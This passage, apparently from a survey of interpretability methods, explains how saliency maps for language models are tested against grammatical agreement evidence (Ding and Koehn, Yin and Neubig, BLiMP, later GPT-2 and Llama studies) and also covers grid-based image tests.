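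For example, suppose the model's final representation of the text has just two entries, one for number and one for topic. The word "people" adds 2 to the first, and "polling station" adds 2 to the second. The output layer computes the score of "vote" with weights (1, 1), so each contributes 2 and the map gives them equal importance. A probe for plural might learn the weights (1, 0). Then "people" still contributes 2, but "polling station" contributes nothing. Real representations have hundreds of entries and do not separate number from topic so neatly, but the probe filters out gradients unrelated to number in the same way.

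This solves the problem by changing the model. The map explains why the probe chose "plural", which may not be why the original model chose "vote". The layers below the probe are the same, but the probe learns to predict grammatical number from any part of the representation that reveals it, including parts that the original output layer may not use. A high score on "people" therefore shows that information about its number reached the last layer, but not whether the original model used it to pick a word.

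### Four test sets

Ding and Koehn built two test sets for number and two for gender, with one natural and one artificial set for each.

| Test set | Agreement | Text | Cases | Example, with the tag the model should predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Number | Newspaper sentences | 1,448 | "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" (plural) |
| Syneval | Number | Sentences from templates | 6,280 | "the consultant that loves the parents" (singular) |
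| CoNLL | Gender | Documents, mostly several hundred words | 586 | A report on Ehud Barak by a journalist named Eve (masculine) |
| Winobias | Gender | Sentences from templates | 1,000 | "The bride examined the son for injuries because" (feminine) |

From the Penn Treebank's 49,168 sentences, they kept only those with at least one attractor and left out every case where the verb directly follows its subject. This removes the easy sentences that made the last-word rule so successful on Wikipedia. They also required at least one attractor to be close to the subject or after it. In CoNLL, the last person mentioned before the pronoun always has the wrong gender.

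The artificial sets have exactly one cue and one attractor per sentence, so a random saliency map passes half the time. A method that always chose the noun nearest to the verb would pass 14 percent of Syneval cases when the model's prediction is correct and 86 percent when it is wrong.

The gender annotations are less reliable than those for number. CoNLL records which words refer to the same person, but Ding and Koehn could not use its gender information because the documentation was missing. They inferred gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and, where these were absent, used a program that guesses it from names. They checked the results by hand and judged most of them correct. In Winobias, either pronoun is possible (the bride or the son could be the one with a reason), so there is no correct answer, and they treat the feminine pronoun as expected.

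### Which maps passed

The models were an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) with 154 million and a transformer with 247 million. Ding and Koehn trained all three on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They were strong for their type at the time, and far larger than the 50-unit networks of 2018. The table shows the percentage of maps that passed, counting correct and wrong predictions together.

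| Model | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 46.3 | 51.1 | 66.9 | 24.2 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 57.5 | 70.7 | 50.3 | 79.0 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 69.7 | 79.7 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
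| Transformer | Plain gradient | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

All three methods use the dot product here, so the "plain gradient" is gradient times input.

SmoothGrad produces the most plausible maps for the transformer on every test set, but for the QRNN it does worse than Integrated Gradients on three of the four. In Ding and Koehn's figures, both methods beat the plain gradient in every case except the QRNN on CoNLL, where SmoothGrad passes 50.3 percent of the time and the plain gradient passes 66.9 percent. Ding and Koehn nevertheless describe both methods as consistently better than the plain gradient.

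On Syneval with the LSTM, the plain gradient passes only 30.4 percent of the time, although a random map would pass 50 percent. When there is one cue and one attractor, reversing the sign of every score turns each failure into a pass, so the reversed maps would pass almost 70 percent of the time. The maps evidently contain information about number, but often with the wrong sign.

On CoNLL, the recurrent networks score well below the transformer, although they predict gender nearly as accurately. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through hundreds of steps in a recurrent network, while attention connects distant words directly. If so, the low scores reflect a weakness of gradient methods on long texts and provide little evidence about what these networks relied on.

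On the Penn Treebank, maps tend to pass less often when the prediction is wrong. With the LSTM, Integrated Gradients passes 85.6 percent of the time when the prediction is correct and 57.1 percent when it is wrong. With the transformer, SmoothGrad drops from 85.1 to 73.7 percent, but the second figure comes from only about 117 sentences because the transformer makes few mistakes. On CoNLL, six of the nine combinations of model and method instead pass more often when the prediction is wrong. One possible reason is that the person mentioned last in these sentences always has the gender that a wrong prediction calls for, so a method that favours recent words passes.

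### A pass for "the consultant that loves the parents"

The pass rule looks only at nouns in the two sets. Suppose a model reads this phrase, correctly predicts a singular verb, and a saliency method gives these invented scores:

| the | consultant | that | loves | the | parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The cue "consultant" scores 0.30 and the attractor "parents" scores −0.15, so the map passes. But the highest score, 0.60, is on "loves", which the rule ignores. The map would still pass if "loves" scored 60, or if "consultant" scored 0.02 and "parents" 0.01. The map would be a miss under the subject rule of Poerner and colleagues. Their number rule is ambiguous here because they describe it as requiring a noun, but their formula also assigns a number to present-tense verbs, which would make "loves" a hit.

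The score on "loves" may be correct. The verb is singular because "consultant" is, so a model could infer the number from the verb as easily as from the noun. The same is true of "few". Requiring the noun to score highest would penalize a saliency method for correctly showing that the model used the verb. Ignoring every word except the nouns avoids this, but the test then cannot determine whether the verb's score reflects what the model did. Ding and Koehn acknowledge that their test disregards most of the text. They consider this inevitable because the annotations don't cover the other words, and they rely on a second pair of tests for those.

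### Changing the words or the model

These additional tests concern faithfulness. Ding and Koehn use a working definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, under which a faithful map should stay the same if a change doesn't alter how the model reaches its decision. They try two such changes.

One test replaces nouns with others of the same gender or number. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and "she" should follow both for the same reason. This test uses only the artificial sets, where templates make such swaps easy. The other test uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original, and compares the two models' maps for the same text. The smaller LSTM and QRNN each have one layer fewer than the originals, and the smaller transformer has 4 layers instead of 16.

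In both cases they measure the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores, $a$ and $b$, over all the words:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The table lists these correlations for maps of the feminine tag beside the pass rates on Winobias.

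| Model | Method | Maps that pass (%) | Correlation after word substitution | Correlation with distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 40.3 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 98.4 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 88.1 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 24.2 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 79.0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 76.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
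| Transformer | Plain gradient | 78.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 99.4 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 80.6 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With the QRNN, SmoothGrad passes the plausibility test 79 percent of the time, the best result for that model on Winobias. But its maps before and after a substitution have a correlation of only 0.18 for the feminine tag and 0.24 for the masculine. The plain gradient has a higher correlation, 0.57, but passes the test only 24.2 percent of the time. In Ding and Koehn's examples, SmoothGrad ranks the two nouns correctly, but the scores of the other words change from one sentence to the next. The plain gradient repeats much the same wrong ranking.

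The SmoothGrad maps for the LSTM and the distilled LSTM correlate at just 0.07, even though nearly all of them rank the feminine noun above the masculine one when they should. The pass rates are 98.4 percent for the LSTM and 94.8 percent for the distilled LSTM.

Removing a layer can also change how plausible the maps are. On Syneval, Integrated Gradients passes 79.7 percent of the time with the four-layer QRNN and 98.1 percent with its three-layer imitation. Ding and Koehn trained a range of smaller transformers and found no clear pattern in how depth, width or the number of attention heads affects the results. They advise testing a saliency method on the exact model it will be used with.

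Later researchers treat both consistency tests as measures of faithfulness, for instance in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022). This assumes that the model's reasoning stayed the same, which nobody checked. A model may rely heavily on "nun" but less on "woman", using more of the rest of the sentence instead, and a faithful map should then change. A distilled model learns to reproduce the original's outputs, but with a quarter of the layers it may well compute them differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, find hidden assumptions in many evaluations of saliency methods and urge researchers to stop competing for better scores on unreliable tests.

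High scores also don't prove that a method explains the model. A program could look up each noun in a dictionary, give 1 to those that match the predicted gender, and give 0 to every other word. It would use nothing from the model except its prediction. Its maps would still always pass the plausibility test, and they would correlate perfectly after a substitution and between the original and distilled models whenever both predict the same tag. Like the edge detector on photographs, the program would produce maps that look right without explaining anything. Ding and Koehn's tests are therefore better at identifying bad methods than at confirming good ones. Ding and Koehn put the requirement more hopefully, saying that a map is trustworthy only if it does well on both kinds of test.

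### When the model relies on another word

Ding and Koehn found a case in which the subject may not have mattered to a correct prediction. The text begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", and the next word should be a singular verb because its subject is "fact". The distilled transformer predicted this correctly, but all three saliency methods gave the highest score to "recovery", which is singular but not the subject. The maps pass the test because "recovery" counts as a cue, but they would fail if only the subject counted. Which result is fair depends on whether the model used "recovery". That all three methods agree suggests it did, but they all use gradients and could share the same error. A more direct test would make "recovery" plural, leave "fact" unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes.

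The wrong noun probably sometimes affects which verb a language model predicts. People often fail to notice the mistake in "The key to the cabinets are rusty", because the plural "cabinets" makes "are" sound acceptable. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that transformer language models reliably reproduce this effect, called agreement attraction, in sentences of this form. For these models, a faithful saliency map for "are" should assign some importance to "cabinets". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may predict the verb from specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule of agreement.

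At least one small model also appears to use the subject when predicting the verb. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an internal feature of Pythia-70m that is active on singular subjects. Removing this feature from the subject made singular verbs less likely, and adding it to subjects that normally lack it made singular verbs more likely. Unlike grammatical annotation, such an intervention shows what the model uses. The result supports using the subject as expected evidence in that model, though other words may also contribute.

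Sometimes a text contains several equally good cues. Researchers often avoid this by choosing sentences in which a single word determines the correct prediction, as in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) instead uses short biographies with two to six cues. In one about the actor Ron Masak, the model has to predict "his" in "much of his work", and the earlier words "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He" are all cues for it.

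To see which cue mattered, they made a copy of every text with the genders reversed. They then ran each model on the original while replacing one word's internal values with those from the copy, and recorded how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Both models predicted the pronoun correctly, but BERT, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, depended most on the first cue, while GPT-2, which sees only the words before it, depended most on the last.

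If a test accepted only the first mention as correct, a faithful saliency map of GPT-2 would fail. Ding and Koehn's rule avoids this by allowing any cue to have the highest score. But this also means the rule cannot distinguish a method that finds the right cue from one that finds any noun of the right gender.

### Tests on newer models

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) returned to the stricter question of whether the map points to the subject. It used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the only nouns between the subject and the verb were one to four attractors. Instead of using a probe, it explained the difference between the model's raw scores for the two forms of the verb, such as "vote" and "votes". Because the two forms share a topic, this removes much of what the probe was meant to remove and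 leaves the model unchanged.

They tested BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, each in two sizes, the largest with three billion parameters. They evaluated only correct predictions and counted a hit if either of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT base (%) | BERT large (%) | GPT-2 small (%) | GPT-2 XL (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
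| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient size | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The first three methods split the raw score into contributions that add up to it. LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes contributions back through them. ALTI-Logit traces the contributions of the attention layers back to the input tokens, but not those of the layers in between.

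ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP does best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the results differ between such similar models. On the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit also gives a high score to the beginning-of-text marker. Gradient times input is close to chance on GPT-2, which is consistent with its poor results in 2021, when it was called the "plain gradient". Arras and colleagues left out SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients because users cannot tune their settings, such as the amount of noise or the baseline, without expected evidence. This objection is reasonable, as Ding and Koehn had checked their settings on a small set of held-out examples, but the comparison therefore omits the method with the best results on the 2021 transformer.

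Even the best maps spread their scores widely. Arras and colleagues also computed the share of all positive scores that falls on the subject, the textual counterpart of the energy-based pointing game. This share never exceeds 41 percent, compared with 13 to 15 percent for random maps on GPT-2 and Llama. Another test required positive scores on the subject and none anywhere else. Random maps meet this standard for half of the tokens, and ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP all did worse. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the standard, since there is no good reason to expect every word outside the subject to count against the prediction or have no effect.

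Arras and colleagues also found an error in an earlier set of expected evidence. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which introduced ALTI-Logit, reported that its maps matched the linguistic evidence better than gradient and erasure maps did. But its agreement test took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. The test's score is the reciprocal of the correct subject's rank in the map, averaged over all sentences, so a perfect score is 1. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, so the faulty labels had made the method seem much less plausible than it was. The corrected labels come from a parser that also makes mistakes, but Arras and colleagues do not expect these to affect the comparison between methods.

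Some researchers instead use the scores to learn about the model. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) compares how much attention a model pays to the subject and to the attractor when it reaches the verb, and treats more attention to the attractor as a sign of stronger attraction. In an agreement test, the same scores would count as errors of the method. Neither interpretation is safe without a separate reason to trust attention weights. Amirzadeh and colleagues found that raw attention showed no clear preference among the cues in their biographies, while two other methods did.

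### Beyond English

Ding and Koehn tested only English and hoped to extend their work to languages with richer inflection. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applies the same idea to French speech recognition. Many French words sound the same in the singular and the plural, such as "livre" and "livres", so a speech recognition model has to infer the spelling from a neighbouring word, here "le" or "les". The paper uses such pairs, along with verbs that agree with their subjects, because grammar gives a strong expectation of which part of the recording should matter.

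Test sentences exist for other languages too. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers English, French, German, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian, though it uses the sentences to intervene inside the models, not to score saliency maps. Its Russian examples show a difficulty with richer inflection. Russian past-tense verbs change with the gender of the subject, so "he walked" and "she walked" have different verb forms. When a model predicts a later "he" or "she", the verb is as good a clue as the noun. A rule that compares only nouns would leave out the verb, as the English rule leaves out "loves", and this would happen far more often in Russian.

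A method that does well in one language may not do well in another. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined 29 languages and five model families, and found that multilingual models partly reuse the same attention heads for agreement across languages. The overlap was larger among languages whose verbs visibly change with the subject than in comparisons with languages whose verbs do not. Verb agreement cannot supply expected evidence in languages without such changes, such as Mandarin.

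## Minimal pairs and explanations of one word rather than another

Ding and Koehn's probe isolates one requirement on the next word by changing the model. One can also leave the model unchanged and ask the narrower question of why it predicted this word rather than a particular other word, the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022) brought this kind of question to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, taking the idea from a 1990 essay by the philosopher Peter Lipton.

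Yin and Neubig use the example "Can you stop the dog from", after which GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary gradient-times-input map usually gives its highest score to the last word, here "from", which makes sense because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" have that ending too. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the map highlighted "dog". When they asked why it did not predict "walking", the map highlighted "stop", since people usually want to stop something unwelcome.

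### Subtracting the foil

The method explains the difference between two outputs instead of a single output. Let $s_t$ be the model's raw score for the predicted word and $s_f$ its raw score for the foil. With $e_i$ for the embedding of word $i$, the gradient of the difference is

$$g^*_i = \frac{\partial (s_t - s_f)}{\partial e_i}$$

Yin and Neubig adapt three saliency methods. The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the entries of $g^*_i$, and contrastive gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding:

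$$\text{score}_i = \lVert g^*_i \rVert_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{score}_i = g^*_i \cdot e_i$$

Contrastive erasure replaces the embedding of word $i$ with zeros and records how far the lead of the predicted word over the foil shrinks:

$$\text{score}_i = \big(s_t(x) - s_f(x)\big) - \big(s_t(x_{\neg i}) - s_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

The difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the corresponding log probabilities, $\ln(p_t/p_f)$, because the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels out.

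Some invented gradient-times-input scores show how the subtraction works:

| | Can | you | stop | the | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "barking" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "crying" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| "walking" | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| "barking" minus "walking" | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

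"From" has the highest score for all three words, but its scores are almost equal, so both of its differences are close to zero. With "barks" as the foil, "from" would probably have the highest difference. A difference of zero therefore means only that a word did not help the model choose between the two candidates, and the model might have predicted neither candidate without "from".

For gradient times input and erasure, one can compute the two ordinary maps and subtract them, as in the table. For the gradient norm, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. If a word has the gradient (3, 1) for the predicted word and (3, −1) for the foil, both norms are 4 and their difference is 0. But the difference between the gradients is (0, 2), which has a norm of 2.

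Yin and Neubig also tried the method on English-to-French translation. When a model translated "your" as the formal "votre", the ordinary map highlighted only English words, which do not indicate how formal the French should be. The map for "votre" rather than the informal "ton" also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", two formal words the model had already written.

The foil can be any word in the vocabulary. In a sentence about general relativity, GPT-2 relied on "relativity" to predict "black" rather than another colour, presumably because the next words were "black hole". This seems sensible, but nobody has marked which words the map should highlight in such cases, so Yin and Neubig tested the maps on grammar.

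### Expected evidence from sentence pairs

A minimal pair is two almost identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs in English. A program generated the sentences by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set, and their majority vote agreed with the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time.

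The collection was designed to test whether language models give the acceptable sentence a higher probability. It supplies a predicted word and a foil but does not mark which earlier words determine which one is acceptable. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find these words, using programs that parse sentences and work out what pronouns refer to. Their text mentions 12 sets, but their tables list 11.

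| What the pair tests | Sets | Example (acceptable word / foil) | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | 2 | Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | "teenagers" |
| Verb that needs a living agent | 1 | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | "respected" |
| Agreement of "this", "those" etc. with a noun | 4 | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | "this" |
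| Negative polarity | 1 | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | "Even" |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3 | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | "sketch" |

### Three ways to score a map

Yin and Neubig compare each map with the expected evidence in three ways:

- **Dot product** adds up the scores of the expected words.
- **Probes needed** goes down the list of words from the highest score to the lowest and records how far one must go to find an expected word.
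- **Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** takes the rank of the first expected word in each of $N$ sentences and averages the reciprocals:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_n}$$

Take "A sketch of lights", followed by "doesn't" rather than "don't", and two invented maps whose absolute scores add up to 1:

| | A | sketch | of | lights | Dot product | Probes needed | Reciprocal rank |
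|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second map | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

(By the definition in the paper, the first map would need two probes and the second one. The published averages are often below 1, so the count evidently starts at zero.)

The second map ranks "sketch" first and marks the plural "lights" as evidence against "doesn't", as a grammarian would expect. The first map ranks "lights" above "sketch" but has twice the dot product. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* uses only MRR, because the dot product favours the gradient norm, whose scores are never negative, and because the probes-needed metric gives nearly the same information as MRR.

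The published results confirm the problem with the dot product. Averaged over the 11 sets for GPT-2, the dot product is 0.49 for the contrastive gradient norm, 0.35 for random maps and 0.15 for contrastive gradient times input. Scores from the first two are never negative. By MRR, contrastive gradient times input is the best of the three.

### Results for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2, which they describe as having 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. This table averages their MRR figures over the 11 sets.

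| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

The contrastive maps have the higher average every time, but most of the gains are small, and random scores do almost as well. Of the 66 combinations of model, method and set, the ordinary maps beat random scores in 31 and the contrastive maps in 44. Random scores do this well because the texts are short, often with only a few words before the predicted one.

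The averages also hide a bias towards the last word. In four of the sets, the expected evidence usually comes directly before the predicted word, as "this" does before "mouse". In those sets, the ordinary gradient-times-input map for GPT-2 scores between 0.91 and 0.98, better than the contrastive version. In the other seven, it scores below random. Putting an adjective between the determiner and the noun, as in "those lucky guys", reduces the score from 0.98 to 0.35. The near-perfect scores therefore seem to come from a tendency to mark the last word, which is usually the right one in those four sets. Yin and Neubig report that for most methods, the advantage of the contrastive version grows with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

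### Later tests with the same expected evidence

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* reuses nine of the sets on six models, among them three sizes of GPT-2. All its maps are contrastive. Besides ALTI-Logit, it introduces a simpler method called Logit, which also splits the raw score into contributions but assumes that each position in the network still represents its original token in every layer. These are the average MRR figures for the smallest and largest GPT-2:

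| Method | GPT-2 small (124 million) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Contrastive gradient times input does no better than chance here, whereas Yin and Neubig's figures for the same nine sets average 0.61. The reason for this gap is unclear. It is also not certain which GPT-2 model they tested. They may have used GPT-2 small, since their gradient-norm results differ from the later ones by only 0.01 on average for that model, but by 0.06 for GPT-2 XL.

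The same paper includes a test with names, such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to". The next word should be "Evelyn" rather than "Lee", and the test treats the earlier "Evelyn" as the correct evidence. On such sentences with GPT-2, ALTI-Logit and Logit both score a perfect 1.0, while gradient times input scores 0.11 to 0.13, about half the random score. The second "Lee" arguably matters as much as "Evelyn", because it shows who is giving the grape, but a saliency map that ranked it first would score lower.

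In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) used five sets of minimal pairs and RoBERTa, a model that fills in a masked word from the text on both sides. They first trained RoBERTa further to choose the acceptable word over the foil. To score each word in the text, their method applies the model's output layer to that word's final representation, takes the raw score for the predicted word, and multiplies it by the length of the scored word's original embedding. They measured the dot product and average precision, which has the same formula as the AUPRC used for human highlights. NormXLogit had the highest dot product in almost every layer.

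Abbasi and colleagues present this as a test of both plausibility and faithfulness, since the model ought to rely on the word that decides the grammar. That view is hard to reconcile with their finding that maps for the word "plural", which was not the word the model had to fill in, matched the expected evidence better than those from any other method they tried. They suggest this is because all five sets concern grammatical number. If so, a map can match the evidence by showing where the text carries information about number, without explaining why the model chose the word it did.

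They also tested the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only by deleting words in other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The closest comparison for newer language models is Arras and colleagues' test on Llama 3.2, which used Wikipedia sentences instead of templates.

### Is the expected evidence right?

The rule for negative polarity is the least convincing. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that normally need a particular context, such as a negation or "only". Yin and Neubig call "even" the negative polarity item and mark it as the evidence for "often" rather than "ever" in "Even these trucks have often slowed". According to Warstadt and colleagues, the negative polarity item is "ever", which is unacceptable here because nothing in the sentence provides such a context. In another of their sets, "Only Bill would ever complain" is acceptable and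 "Even Bill would ever complain" is not.

"Even" therefore matters only because it takes the place of "only". A related set includes "Many skateboards also roll", which has no "even", but "ever" would be just as wrong there as in the sentence about trucks. The real reason for avoiding "ever" is that a word like "only" is missing, and a saliency map can score only the words that are present.

With GPT-Neo, ordinary erasure scores 0.96 on this set and contrastive erasure scores 0.56, below the random baseline of 0.63. The contrastive map is much worse by the rule, but it may be the more accurate one if "even" has little to do with the choice between "often" and "ever". GPT-2 may not have had a good reason for the choice. Warstadt and colleagues found that a version with 774 million parameters preferred the acceptable sentence in only 55 percent of these pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing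 and 83 percent for individual people.

A contrast also isolates a single reason only if the two words differ in just one way. "Waitresses" and "picture" differ in number as well as in whether they name living things, and "some" goes more naturally with a plural noun. If GPT-2 chose "waitresses" partly because of "some", a faithful map would highlight "some" and score lower as a result. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* leaves out two subject-verb sets for a similar reason. Many sentences in those sets begin like "Many people have", where the model could get the number from "many" as easily as from "people".

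The same paper offers some support for the rules. In GPT-2 XL, the expected evidence tends to contribute less to the acceptable word's lead when the model prefers the foil, as one would expect if the model relies on that evidence. However, ALTI-Logit, the method used to measure the contributions, works by dividing up the lead itself, so a smaller lead partly implies smaller contributions.

The templates are another weakness. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, criticise the sentences in each set for having essentially the same structure. In the pronoun sets, the correct noun is the only one before the pronoun. In the subject-verb sets, the subject is always the first noun, even when another noun follows it. The paper is about tests of grammatical knowledge, but the problem is at least as serious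 for saliency maps, because a program that always marked the first noun would get a perfect score on five of Yin and Neubig's 11 sets without using the language model.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object to implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt this, because the implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast. Subtracting the foil does not remove such an interaction, since it cancels only what affects both words equally.

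### Can people predict the model's choice?

Yin and Neubig also ran an experiment that does not depend on their rules. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Half of the 20 word pairs, such as "is" and "are", came from *BLiMP*. The others, such as "son" and "brother", were words that the model often confuses. For each word pair, a student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so a student who always chose the correct word would have done no better than chance.

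| Explanation | Correct guesses (%) | When GPT-2 was right (%) | When GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Found useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

The contrastive maps raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over the ordinary ones, or 12 to 13 more correct guesses out of about 800 for each kind of explanation. Yin and Neubig call the difference significant, but their statistical model, which accounts for differences between students and word pairs, gives a borderline p-value of 0.050. The effect on perceived usefulness is clearer, especially for erasure.

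It is unclear where the improvement comes from. In the table, the contrastive maps help mainly when GPT-2 was wrong, but the statistical model shows a significant gain when GPT-2 was right and a small, insignificant loss when it was wrong. The cases where GPT-2 was wrong matter more for judging an explanation, because someone who knows English can often guess GPT-2's choice when it is correct. When GPT-2 chose the wrong word, students with contrastive maps recognised this 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

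## Inputs in which the experimenter placed the evidence

In the tests so far, someone judged which part of an existing picture or text ought to matter, but the model may have relied on another part. An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by constructing the input, the training data or even the network so that only certain parts of the input can account for the prediction. Such tests are meant to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility, and they come closer to doing so the more firmly the experimenter has ruled out other evidence.

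### Joined pictures and joined texts

The simplest construction joins several inputs with different labels. For images, researchers arrange photographs of different classes in a grid, compute the saliency map for one class, and check whether the high scores fall on the photograph of that class. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image tests with built-in expected evidence, five of which use grids or similar layouts. One adapts the pointing game to grids of n by n pictures. Another measures the share of a map's scores in the right cells, as the energy-based pointing game does with boxes. Researchers can assemble a grid from labelled photographs without drawing boxes or retraining the network.

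It is harder to score well on a grid than on a bounding box with a saliency map that ignores the network. An edge detector does not distinguish the photograph of the sink from the other three in a two-by-two grid, and a uniform map puts only 25 percent of its energy in the right cell. Grids are also fairer to a network that recognises sinks by their faucets, because the whole photograph of the sink counts as expected evidence and a map that peaks on the faucet is a hit. But the test cannot show whether the network used the faucet or the sink itself.

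The grid test still assumes that the network finds its evidence for "sink" only in the sink photograph. If the network also reacts to a faucet in a neighbouring photograph of a bathtub, a faithful map loses points. One design in the review modifies the network so that the other cells cannot influence the score of a class. Any weight that a map places outside the right cell is then an error, and the grid tests faithfulness to the modified network. For an unmodified network, the grid tests faithfulness only if such influences are small.

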